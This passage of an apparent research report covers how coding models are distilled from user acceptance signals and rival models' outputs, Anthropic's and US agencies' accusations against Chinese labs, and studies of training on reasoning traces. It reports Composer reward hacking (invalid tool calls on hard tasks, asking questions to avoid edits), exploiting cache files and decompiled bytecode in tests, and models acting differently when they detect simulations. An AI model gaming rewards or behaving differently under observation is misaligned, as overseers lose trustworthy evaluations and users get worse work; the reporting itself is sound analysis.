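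Records of use shaped this training less directly. Cursor chose the mix of tasks to match what people commonly use the product for, and built a private benchmark, CursorBench, from its own engineers' sessions. The median CursorBench task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public SWE-bench sets, and its problem description is only 390 characters long. The scores below come from Cursor's harness, with the developers' own figures in brackets.

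| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the base | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than its base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, on CursorBench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it gained almost nine points over the base model's score in Cursor's harness, but less than one point over the score Moonshot reports. Much of the nine-point gain may therefore come from familiarity with Cursor's tools, just as the open student models in earlier experiments came to depend on one harness. On Terminal-Bench, the gain is still 11 points over Moonshot's reported score. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of real users' reactions.

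Accept-or-reject signals grade a whole session at once. If the agent calls a tool that does not exist and then makes hundreds of sound calls, the mistake barely affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor added a more precise signal, described in *Introducing Composer 2.5*. The developers insert a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and compute the model's token probabilities with the hint in place. They then train the model to match those probabilities without the hint. This is distillation in the strict sense, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss, but the teacher and the student are the same model. Cursor can do this because it has all of Composer's token probabilities.

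### Whose edits the models learned from

Tab and Composer 1.5 each learned from users' reactions to changes it had just proposed. Cursor's model wrote the code, and users judged it. This training can't transfer skills from Claude or GPT to Composer, because it uses no text from either. Cursor mainly needs the user's permission to train this way.

A tool company could also collect the edits that users accepted from a rival's model and fine-tune its own model on them. This is distillation on outputs filtered by users, and it would be subject to the rival's terms of service. It also differs from training with the policy gradient, which needs samples from the model being trained. Correcting for samples from another model requires the probability that model gave each token, which closed models often do not expose. A company with only the text of a rival's edits would normally use supervised fine-tuning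 instead.

Cursor's posts describe learning from users' reactions to its own models. They do not show that Tab or Composer learned from edits by OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The record is less clear for the Grok models, which Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division.

| Model | Base | What the developers disclose about Cursor data |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2, March 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | tasks that reflect common uses of Cursor |
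| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, grounded in real codebases |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | no earlier model listed | trillions of tokens, including interactions between developers and agents |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | Grok 4.5 | further "anonymized Cursor workflow data" |
| Grok 4.7, September 2026 | a new base, larger than Grok 4.6's | nothing specific in the announcements |

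*Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5* (Çelebi, 2026) reports that Cursor launched the model without naming Kimi, and that a user then found the name in a model identifier. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement from Moonshot's Kimi account that Cursor had access through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorized commercial partnership. Willison also quotes Cursor's description of the first Composer, from October 2025, as a mixture-of-experts model, which identifies its architecture but not its base model.

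Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* lists "developer-agent interactions" among the trillions of tokens of Cursor data used to train the model. Cursor's users could choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as well as Cursor's own, so an unfiltered sample of their sessions would contain a great deal of text written by rival models. The announcement does not specify which models' sessions were included or whether the training masked the agents' own tokens. Much of a session is code that the agent read, so trillions of tokens could go into training without any written by a rival model.

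The summaries of training data that AI developers publish for the European Union do not settle the matter. In July, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) attributed the model's synthetic data to xAI's internal models and did not name Cursor. The August update, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), lists Cursor workflow data as part of the additional training for Grok 4.6. It also states that "other models" generated some synthetic data, including for coding. This is weak evidence that rivals' models were used, because the question being answered also covers a developer's own unreleased models. A footnote in the Grok 4.5 model card also mentions supplemental training on Cursor workflow data, so SpaceXAI had used such data before Grok 4.6.

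The best evidence against heavy reliance on rivals' text comes from Grok 4.6's supervised fine-tuning. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) explains that Grok 4.5 regenerated the sessions for this stage and that model-based checks removed problematic ones. Regeneration keeps the task and replaces the agent's tokens, so at this stage Grok 4.6 imitated Grok 4.5. If Grok 4.5 had learned from rivals' edits, though, some of their influence could still have reached Grok 4.6. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), Grok 4.7 has a new base and a longer reinforcement learning run on problems that take many hours. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* again describes the training as joint.

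Cursor's rules for its users don't settle the question either. For users who turn Privacy Mode off, Cursor's data-use page makes no exception for code that another company's model wrote. The terms of service, as quoted by the archive ConductAtlas, bar Cursor from training on content, or letting a third party do so, unless the user has explicitly agreed. In February 2026, Cursor still promised in its entry in Slack's app directory that data would never be used for third-party training. Grok 4.5 came out in July, a month before SpaceX became Cursor's owner. It is debatable whether SpaceXAI counted as a third party to a jointly trained model, but a user who had read the Slack entry might reasonably have been surprised.

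None of this is evidence of a breach. OpenAI gave notice in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end its contract with Cursor, citing its past experience with Elon Musk's companies.

### How acceptance changes what a student learns

The open experiments often kept only the runs that passed a test. Keeping only the edits that users accept works the same way, and its effect has a simple formula. In a given situation, let p(y) be the probability that the teacher proposes edit y, and a(y) the probability that the user accepts it. Edit y enters the training data only if both happen, so its share of the data is

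$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)\,a(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,a(y')}$$

Fine-tuning pulls the student towards the distribution of its training examples, so q replaces p as the target. The denominator is the fraction of samples that survive the filter. Suppose the teacher alternates between two fixes for the same bug.

| Edit | Teacher proposes it | User accepts it | Both happen | Share of the kept samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
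| A | 60% | 30% | 18% | 36% |
| B | 40% | 80% | 32% | 64% |

Users accepted 50% of the teacher's edits, so half of the samples remain after filtering. The student's preference is the reverse of the teacher's. If the student matched the new target exactly, users would accept 62% of its edits (0.36 × 0.3 + 0.64 × 0.8). A student trained only on the teacher's accepted edits can therefore do better than the teacher by the users' standard.

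The improvement equals the variance of a(y) under the teacher's distribution divided by its mean. Here that is 0.06 / 0.5 = 0.12, the rise from 50% to 62%. A record of acceptance is therefore useful only to the extent that users accept some edits more often than others. If they accepted every edit at the same rate, the variance would be zero, and the filter would discard data without changing the target.

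Filtering also cannot add a correct fix that the teacher never proposes, because p is zero for that fix however well users judge. A company that releases its student and collects new reactions can repeat the process. In the example, a second round would move the split to 17% and 83%. Someone who has only an archive of a rival's accepted edits gets one round, because the archive contains no user reactions to the student.

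### Where the signal misleads

Users often accept code without reading it closely. Suppose edit A contains a subtle error and every user who accepted it did so carelessly. More than a third of the kept data then trains the model to make that error. Dropping edits that users later revert helps only with errors they notice. If users revert half of the acceptances of A and none of B, A's share of the kept data falls from 36% to 22%.

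Survival is still an imperfect measure of quality, because bad code can remain in files that nobody opens again and good code is removed when requirements change. It is also not clearly better than acceptance at predicting what users value. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) compared GitHub Copilot's usage records with a survey of its users, and found that acceptance rate tracked how productive developers felt more closely than measures of how long accepted code survived did. That favours acceptance for a company that wants satisfied customers, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants correct code, since how productive developers feel can differ from how productive they are.

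Many edits are neither fully accepted nor fully rejected. A user may accept a twenty-line change and then rewrite three of the lines. Counting the change as accepted trains the student on the three bad lines, while counting it as rejected discards seventeen good ones. The most useful record includes both the original edit and the corrected version, because together they show a mistake by the teacher and the user's fix. A student trained on the corrected version learns partly from the user, so it could outperform its teacher in a way that filtering alone would not allow.

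The filter also skews the data toward easy tasks. Suppose half of all requests are easy and users accept 80% of the resulting edits, while the other half are hard and users accept 20%. Easy requests then make up four fifths of the kept data, so the student gets less practice on the hard problems, where it most needs help. A developer can correct for this by sampling equally from each kind of task, if they can tell the kinds apart. During Composer 2's reinforcement learning, Cursor gave more weight to harder problems in the later stages, using the number of turns and the amount of reasoning as rough signs of difficulty.

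Training can also raise a model's score without improving its work, and Jackson and colleagues report two clear cases. In one, Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. On tasks that were likely to fail, a genuine attempt received a negative reward on average, while a discarded one received no reward, so Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on those tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

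In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Tab has the same incentive by design. A reward of zero for doing nothing reduces distracting suggestions from an autocomplete model, but it also rewards an agent for avoiding changes its user has asked for. Cursor found that the editing rate would have dropped steeply if it kept this reward, so it changed it.

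The team argues that cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real than in a simulation, where cheating just raises the model's score. That is plausible for failures that users notice and resent. But the team's second example illustrates this poorly, because Cursor's monitoring exposed the model's shift to asking questions, while the reward drawn from users had been encouraging it. Real users seem even less likely to catch a security hole that causes no trouble for a year.

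Simulations have the problem too. Composer 2.5 once recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface that it was supposed to work out for itself. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview on the website of the investor Sequoia Capital, Cursor's Federico Cassano adds that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behave differently in it. That is a good reason to use real sessions alongside simulated ones, despite the faults of the acceptance signal.

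### Merged pull requests as public acceptances

Cursor's records are private, but anyone can collect similar data from GitHub. Coding agents there usually submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that somebody with control of the repository can merge or close. An agent's pull request that gets merged is an accepted edit.

The best-known collection is AIDev, which Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. It began with more than 456,000 pull requests that Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code made in 61,000 repositories, and a later release was roughly twice as large. The data include each pull request's code changes, review history and outcome. The agents worked faster than human developers, but maintainers merged the agents' pull requests less often, and the agents' changes were structurally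 simpler. The last finding suggests that the selection of easy tasks starts when people decide what to give an agent, before anyone accepts or rejects a change.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of the merged ones needed no further changes, so about 46% of all the pull requests were accepted exactly as submitted. The other merged pull requests were revised after submission, so training data built from their final code may include code that the agent didn't write.

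Merge rates like these are not comparable with acceptance rates for autocomplete. Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards found in *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) that Copilot users accepted nearly 30% of its suggestions. Ignoring a suggestion takes no effort, and another appears seconds later, whereas a developer who opens a pull request has usually asked for the work and often looked at it already. Merge rates also depend on when a tool opens the request. A tool that waits until the user has approved the changes will have a higher rate than one that opens a draft before starting, even if their code is equally good.

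A merged pull request has an advantage as training data over an edit accepted with the Tab key, because somebody may have reviewed it line by line. In a one-person project, though, the person who merges it may be the one who asked for it, and may not have read it. Rejected pull requests are also useful when a reviewer explains what was wrong, since Cursor's measures of persistence and dissatisfaction give much less information about the reason.

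A pull request usually omits the searches, failed tests and discarded attempts that led to the final change. Merged pull requests are therefore a poor substitute for traces in teaching a model how to work as an agent. They are better as a source of tasks, at least in projects with tests, because each one pairs a starting state of the repository with a change that a maintainer approved.

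## The collection campaigns attributed to Chinese laboratories

Merged pull requests leave out most of an agent's working steps, but anyone with access to a frontier model can use it to generate complete sessions. Anthropic, and later three US government agencies, have accused Chinese AI laboratories of doing this on a huge scale. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the laboratories would have broken its rules by using Claude at all, whether or not they trained on the output.

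### Anthropic's first disclosure

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these exchanges and targeted agentic coding and tool use, including coordinating several tools in one task. Anthropic linked the traffic to MiniMax through request metadata and infrastructure indicators, then checked the timing against the company's public product roadmap.

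Anthropic noticed this campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The speed suggests that MiniMax had automated its collection well enough to switch models without rebuilding anything, though it proves little by itself because many ordinary customers also switch on release day.

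Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million exchanges on a wider range of skills: tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. It used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic matched the request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

DeepSeek's share was just over 150,000 exchanges. Besides grading, it wanted reasoning on many kinds of tasks, and politically sensitive questions reworded to pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic traced the accounts behind these exchanges to individual researchers.

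Anthropic says it is highly confident in all three attributions and that other companies saw some of the same actors on their own platforms. Metadata that points to named employees is much stronger evidence than request volume or country of origin. But it identifies only who sent the requests, and how the laboratory used the answers mostly has to be inferred from what it asked for.

### The larger counts of September

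Anthropic's later figures are much larger than the February ones. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on September 10, describes activity by seven Chinese laboratories and gives counts for five.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What the laboratory did with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | collected reasoning on software engineering and long agentic tasks to train its Qwen models |
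| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | relayed customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | collected reasoning and relayed requests from users of coding agents |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | collected and cleaned reasoning, graded answers, wrote tasks |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | replayed its own users' conversations and coding sessions |

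Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, makes the GLM models, two of which were teachers in the open experiments. The activity Anthropic describes came after both models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu rotated through 273 accounts over ten days in June to record the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, then sent the recordings back through Claude to clean them for training. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in this cleaning step. It also attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days and describes most of those as cleaning, so it is unclear exactly what the smaller figure covers. Much of the traffic was data processing, so Zhipu obtained fewer new demonstrations than the number of exchanges suggests.

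Zhipu also used Claude to score and filter training data, and to write tasks with their solutions and tests. It later targeted cybersecurity skills. Its researchers first tried Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but stopped using it when the safeguards degraded the results. They switched to another American company's top model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers.

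Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 accounts, and shown customers the answers as if they came from Kimi. DeepSeek did much the same with selected users who ran its models inside coding tools such as Claude Code. Relaying requests this way gives a laboratory working programmers' requests about real codebases, which it can't easily invent, paired with a frontier model's responses. It also exposes those programmers. One Kimi user, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, unknowingly sent Anthropic internal code and working credentials from several Chinese firms.

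Xiaomi served its users with its own MiMo models, then replayed the saved sessions through Claude. Among other things, Claude reconstructed the developer's environment from the transcript so that the old session could be used as a reinforcement learning task. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors that had logged other people's use of Claude, instead of querying Claude itself. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy service, which resells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic concludes that the service's purpose was to collect customers' sessions. That seems likely, although reselling access is also a business in itself.

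In a June letter to two US senators, quoted in a news item carried by the exchange operator Euronext, Anthropic put Alibaba's total at more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. This is compatible with the September total only if Alibaba averaged at least 2.2 million exchanges a day from June 6 to the end of July, close to the reported peak of nearly 3 million, or if the June count missed traffic from May that Anthropic found later.

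### Telling collection from heavy use

A single request from a collector looks like any other user's. In February, Anthropic gave an approximate example in which the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its conclusions on real data and complete reasoning. A consultant might well type the same thing, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all exercising the same narrow skill. Even then, each signal that providers look for has an innocent explanation.

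| Signal | In a collection campaign | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompt structure | one template, filled in thousands of times | an app that puts every customer's question into one template |
| Coordinated accounts | identical patterns of traffic, timed together | a company's scheduled overnight jobs |
| Shared payment | many accounts with the same billing details | an employer paying for its staff |
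| Immediate maximum usage | a new account that reaches its limit at once | a team moving over from another provider |

No single signal is enough to identify a campaign account. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a campaign, and a given signal appears in 80% of those accounts and 5% of the rest. An account with that signal has less than a 2% chance of belonging to a campaign. An account with three such signals would have about an 80% chance if the signals were independent. In practice they are not, because an employer that moves its whole staff to a new provider would set off at least two at once.

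Another useful measure is how much a subscriber uses a plan relative to its price, since a plan priced for one person shouldn't have as much traffic as a whole company.

Detecting a campaign is also easier than identifying who runs it. Collectors mostly use proxy services, and Anthropic saw one such network run more than 20,000 accounts at once while mixing the collection with unrelated customers' requests. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also appeared to carry requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The total for each laboratory therefore depends on sorting mixed traffic correctly, and requests attributed to the wrong laboratory would raise one total and lower another.

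### The government advisory

Two days before Anthropic's September report, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (named as Z.AI) of taking billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

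Much of the reported collection involved coding. The agencies list OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex and xAI's Grok Code Fast-1 among Moonshot's sources. They report that MiniMax used Claude Code and other Claude and Gemini models to improve its M2 model, partly in software engineering, and also used Claude Code for its own development work. StepFun used Claude and GPT models, including GPT-5.1 Codex, to improve the coding and agentic functions of its Step 4 model, and Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 for software engineering among other skills. Zhipu was mainly interested in step-by-step reasoning. According to Pogorelec's (2026) summary of the advisory, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, Zhipu took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for this purpose.

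The companies reached these models through the developers' own programming interfaces, through cloud providers and through aggregators that sell access to many models. They also used grey-market proxy services, known as transfer stations, that hide where a request comes from. Shared pools of premium subscriptions kept the cost down.

The agencies recommend three countermeasures to American AI companies. The first is to watch for the signals described above, especially new accounts that run at full capacity immediately. The second is to share findings with other model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators, since a campaign spread across all of them may look unremarkable to each. The third, and most contentious, is to alter the answers given to suspected collectors without telling them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*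 (2026) lists the alterations as shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, and changes of style. The advisory recommends that providers tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes.

The downgrade is secret because a collector who knew about it would switch accounts. But SecureWorld points out that heavy users with legitimate purposes may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers too. The false-positive arithmetic makes this worry reasonable. A customer banned by mistake can appeal, but one who gets shallower reasoning without being told may just conclude that the model is bad at the job.

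### Problems in the advisory's evidence

According to the advisory, DeepSeek collected material from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. Those dates can't be right, because the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September. The advisory also claims that this material trained DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the Claude models on the list. DeepSeek released later revisions under both names, so the list of sources could still be accurate for those. Somebody probably merged lists from different periods, which makes the advisory a poor guide to which models were trained on which models' output.

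The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence. Anyone may download it, run it on their own machines and train on its output, without needing an account or having to evade regional restrictions. Its inclusion suggests that the agencies listed every American model they could connect to Moonshot's training, whether or not the use was improper.

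The agencies' most striking claim about a single model is that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic, which can see who uses Fable, gives this claim little support. It says the requests Moonshot relayed went overwhelmingly to Opus models, and it mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or the more powerful Mythos. It describes only one attempt on Fable, by Zhipu. The agencies may have other sources, such as intercepted communications or purchased transcripts, but they cite none. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence when US officials first accused Moonshot over Kimi K3 in July, and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations.

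The advisory is also not fully independent of Anthropic. MiniMax's switch within 24 hours, DeepSeek's prompts asking a model to narrate its reasoning and the networks of tens of thousands of accounts all appear in Anthropic's February post. The material on GPT, Gemini and Grok must come from elsewhere, because Anthropic cannot see its competitors' traffic. SecureWorld notes that the agencies infer that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, and that they present no direct evidence of state direction.

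Anthropic has interests of its own, since it competes with these laboratories and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for chip export controls, which it has long supported. Its evidence is still better than the advisory's. It gives dates, account numbers and exact counts, which would be easier to disprove than "billions of tokens", though only for somebody who had the logs. This evidence makes it hard to doubt that several laboratories queried Claude in bulk, against Anthropic's terms. It is less certain how much of the traffic came from each laboratory, and even less certain how the traffic affected their models.

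### The replies

The companies have said little. When TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* covered the February disclosure, none of the three laboratories had responded publicly. Alibaba did not immediately answer questions about the June letter. In September, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not reply to an inquiry made outside office hours, according to the Chinese-language news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026).

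The Chinese government has been more forthcoming. It rejected the July accusation against Moonshot and said China's AI sector had progressed independently, The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reported. After the advisory, China's Commerce Ministry called the American charges baseless in fact and law, according to *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Caixin (财新网). It also accused the United States of trying to monopolise the AI industry.

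A company facing possible sanctions has good reasons to keep quiet whether or not the charges are true, so its silence is weak evidence either way. The ministry's denials are too general to test against Anthropic's claims about particular accounts and dates.

### How much text 13 million exchanges contain

Anthropic counts exchanges, but a student model learns from text, and the number of tokens per exchange depends heavily on what an exchange is. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo 3 models, made the best-known estimate in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written in response to the February disclosure. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he put MiniMax's and Moonshot's collections together at 150 to 400 billion tokens. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges alone would come to 130 to 325 billion.

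That range is reasonable if each exchange is a separate problem with a long answer. But MiniMax was collecting agentic coding, where one exchange is more likely to be a single step of a session. The harness resends the whole session so far with every step, so the same text passes through the provider's servers many times.

If each step adds 1,000 tokens, of which Claude writes 300 and the tools return 700, and a session takes 50 steps, the 13 million exchanges make up 260,000 sessions. The last request in each session contains nearly 50,000 tokens and the average one about 25,000. In total, roughly 325 billion tokens would have passed through the servers, which is the top of Lambert's range, but most of them would be repeated from earlier requests in the same session.

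| What counts | Tokens per exchange | Total for 13 million |
|---|---|---|
| Everything sent and received | about 25,000 | about 325 billion |
| New text only | 1,000 | 13 billion |
| New text written by Claude | 300 | 3.9 billion |

The session length and step sizes are guesses, and the bottom two totals scale directly with the step sizes. Those totals would be several times higher if Claude wrote out long reasoning at each step. The top and bottom rows still differ so much that an estimate in tokens means little unless readers know which tokens it includes.

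The data set for Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would be quite reasonable. By the middle row, MiniMax collected somewhat fewer tokens than Olmo 3's data set contains, and by the top row about sixteen times as many. It collected 2.6 times as many sessions as Raoof and colleagues, whose 100,000 were the largest set in the open experiments. Further runs of the same tasks eventually stopped reliably helping Raoof and colleagues' student models, so the value of MiniMax's collection would depend on how varied its tasks were.

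### Whether distillation is the core of Chinese progress

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, arguing that the campaigns are too large and sophisticated to be a mere supplement. This doesn't follow, because the size of a campaign is evidence of how much a laboratory wanted the data, and the laboratory may still have gained little from it. In a study by He and colleagues, a student model got worse after imitating a larger one. Lambert describes this as a familiar problem. Text from a particular teacher sometimes harms a student for reasons that nobody predicted, and working out how to use that text is itself a research task.

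The advisory also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, which the agencies do not estimate. DeepSeek's technical report presented the figure as the cost of the final training run, excluding earlier research and experiments, so anyone who took it for the full cost of the model was mistaken anyway.

Lambert accepts that MiniMax's and Moonshot's collections could meaningfully improve their models' later training, and that a laboratory short of chips has every reason to rent computing this way. But he doubts that distillation is a crucial factor in the quality of these companies' models. The best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, where most of the computing goes into the student model's own attempts, which another model's text can't replace. Published research from Chinese laboratories shows that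 they are very good at this kind of training.

The September disclosures weaken this argument in two ways. In February, Lambert reasonably expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect, but DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was eighty times as high. And although a student model must make its own attempts in reinforcement learning, someone has to supply the tasks, tests and grades. Zhipu and Xiaomi used Claude for parts of that work, and Alibaba used it to help build training environments.

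Imitation can also make reinforcement learning possible, as it did for Raoof and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter student model. That result doesn't apply well to Moonshot or Alibaba, which could use their own capable agents to produce the first traces. Distillation probably saves such laboratories time and money on skills they could have developed anyway.

Newer claims about the size of the benefit differ. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation gave significant gains in coding, agentic work and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. In an April memorandum, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made a more modest claim than the September advisory, writing that the copied models do not reproduce the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage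 to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) adds that Kratsios expected those abilities to become less dependable as providers get better at blocking collection. Neither the memorandum nor the advisory measures the benefit, and they don't contradict each other, because a copied model can be weaker than the original and still owe most of its ability to it.

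The relaying makes the question harder to answer, because some of what customers admired in Kimi between May and July may have come from Claude. But relaying can't explain how well Kimi performs when other people run it from the published weights, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5.

The open experiments, in which weak students mainly gained an agent's working method, remain the best public evidence of how useful such text is. They also suggest why the laboratories put so much effort into obtaining Claude's hidden reasoning, since Shen and colleagues' student learned nothing measurable from traces without it. Gaining a working method would help a laboratory substantially if its agents were well behind, and the benefit would shrink as they caught up. Measuring the benefit directly would require training the same model with and without the collected text, which only the laboratories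 that hold the text can do.

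## OpenAI's test of how much hidden reasoning adds

A provider can run a similar comparison on its own models because it has the reasoning it withholds from others. OpenAI did so for coding and defensive security work and published the result on November 20, 2026, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Some student models learned from the teacher's exact reasoning and others from high-level summaries of it. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that the students trained on the exact reasoning did better after supervised fine-tuning and a light round of reinforcement learning.

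For the login bug, a summary might read "the credential expires after an hour, so refresh it before retrying". The exact reasoning would also include the wrong guesses, such as a faulty server clock, and the evidence that ruled them out. A student could plausibly learn more about debugging from the wrong guesses than from the conclusion.

The result is stronger because some advantage remained after reinforcement learning, when one would expect practice on tasks to shrink any difference between the two groups. The comparison is evidence that exact reasoning is better training text than a summary, although O'Shei gives the ranking without scores. O'Shei also describes no students trained on actions alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much a student can learn from the tool calls and edits that every customer sees.

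### Training on actions alone

Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) tested this directly in *CoT-Proxy*. The student models were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, open-weight models that reason well about single questions but do badly on long tasks. The teacher models were the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B, whose full reasoning anyone can read, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which returns only summaries of its reasoning.

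The team prepared the teachers' sessions in up to three ways.

- **Full reasoning:** the student learns to write the teacher's reasoning and then its action.
- **Actions only:** the space for reasoning is empty, and the student learns only the command or code that follows.
- **Actions and summaries:** the space is still empty, but a short summary of the teacher's reasoning comes between it and the action. Qwen3.6-27B condensed its own reasoning to at most two sentences per step. For Luna, the team used the summaries that OpenAI returned.

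For "actions only" training, the team also deleted any remarks the teacher made to the user, such as a sentence announcing the next step. During testing, every student could reason before acting, for any length within the token limits.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified and on AppWorld, where an agent operates everyday apps for a user.

| Teacher | Student and test | Untrained | Actions only | Actions and summaries | Full reasoning |
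|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4B, AppWorld | 7.3 | 17.9 | 34.5 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32B, AppWorld | 11.5 | 25.4 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4B, SWE-bench | 2.7 | 5.5 | 15.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32B, SWE-bench | 5.8 | 14.3 | 21.7 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4B, AppWorld | 7.3 | 35.1 | 48.2 | hidden |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 32B, AppWorld | 11.5 | 44.4 | 59.1 | hidden |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4B, SWE-bench | 2.7 | 18.0 | 27.8 | hidden |
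| GPT-5.6 Luna | 32B, SWE-bench | 5.8 | 27.8 | 35.2 | hidden |

Students learned a good deal from actions alone. With Luna as the teacher, actions alone produced 61% to 75% of the gain from actions and summaries together. With the open teacher, the larger student got 85% of the full-reasoning gain on AppWorld and 56% on SWE-bench from actions alone.

On AppWorld, the choice of teacher mattered more than access to its reasoning. Each teacher supplied 270 sessions on the same 90 tasks. The larger student scored 44.4% after training on Luna's actions alone and 27.8% after training on everything the weaker, open teacher wrote, including its reasoning. A developer choosing between a closed frontier model and an open one with readable reasoning might still prefer the closed one. The SWE-bench results can't be compared this way, because Luna's students trained on 2,970 successful sessions and the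 open teacher's students trained on 250 unfiltered ones.

The SWE-bench gains also look better than they are. Before training, Qwen3-32B solved 5.8% of tasks in this harness, but 24.4% in the one that Shen and colleagues used. After training on Luna's actions it reached 27.8%, so it may mostly have learned to work in an unfamiliar harness. About half of its sessions also used up the token budget, which held its score down. Each Luna score on SWE-bench comes from a single training run.

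### Why a student can skip the teacher's reasoning

A model can train with an empty reasoning space and then reason normally, which Kopiczko and colleagues call cross-format transfer. During training, the software supplies the empty space and the model isn't scored on it, so the model doesn't learn to leave it empty. It learns which action follows from a situation, and it can still use what it learned when it reasons first. The team points to an earlier experiment in which a model fine-tuned on harmful data with its reasoning switched off still misbehaved when reasoning was switched back on.

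To stop the student from losing its existing skills, the team mixed in answers that it had written before training, on mathematics, chat and following instructions. The loss adds one term to ordinary fine-tuning:

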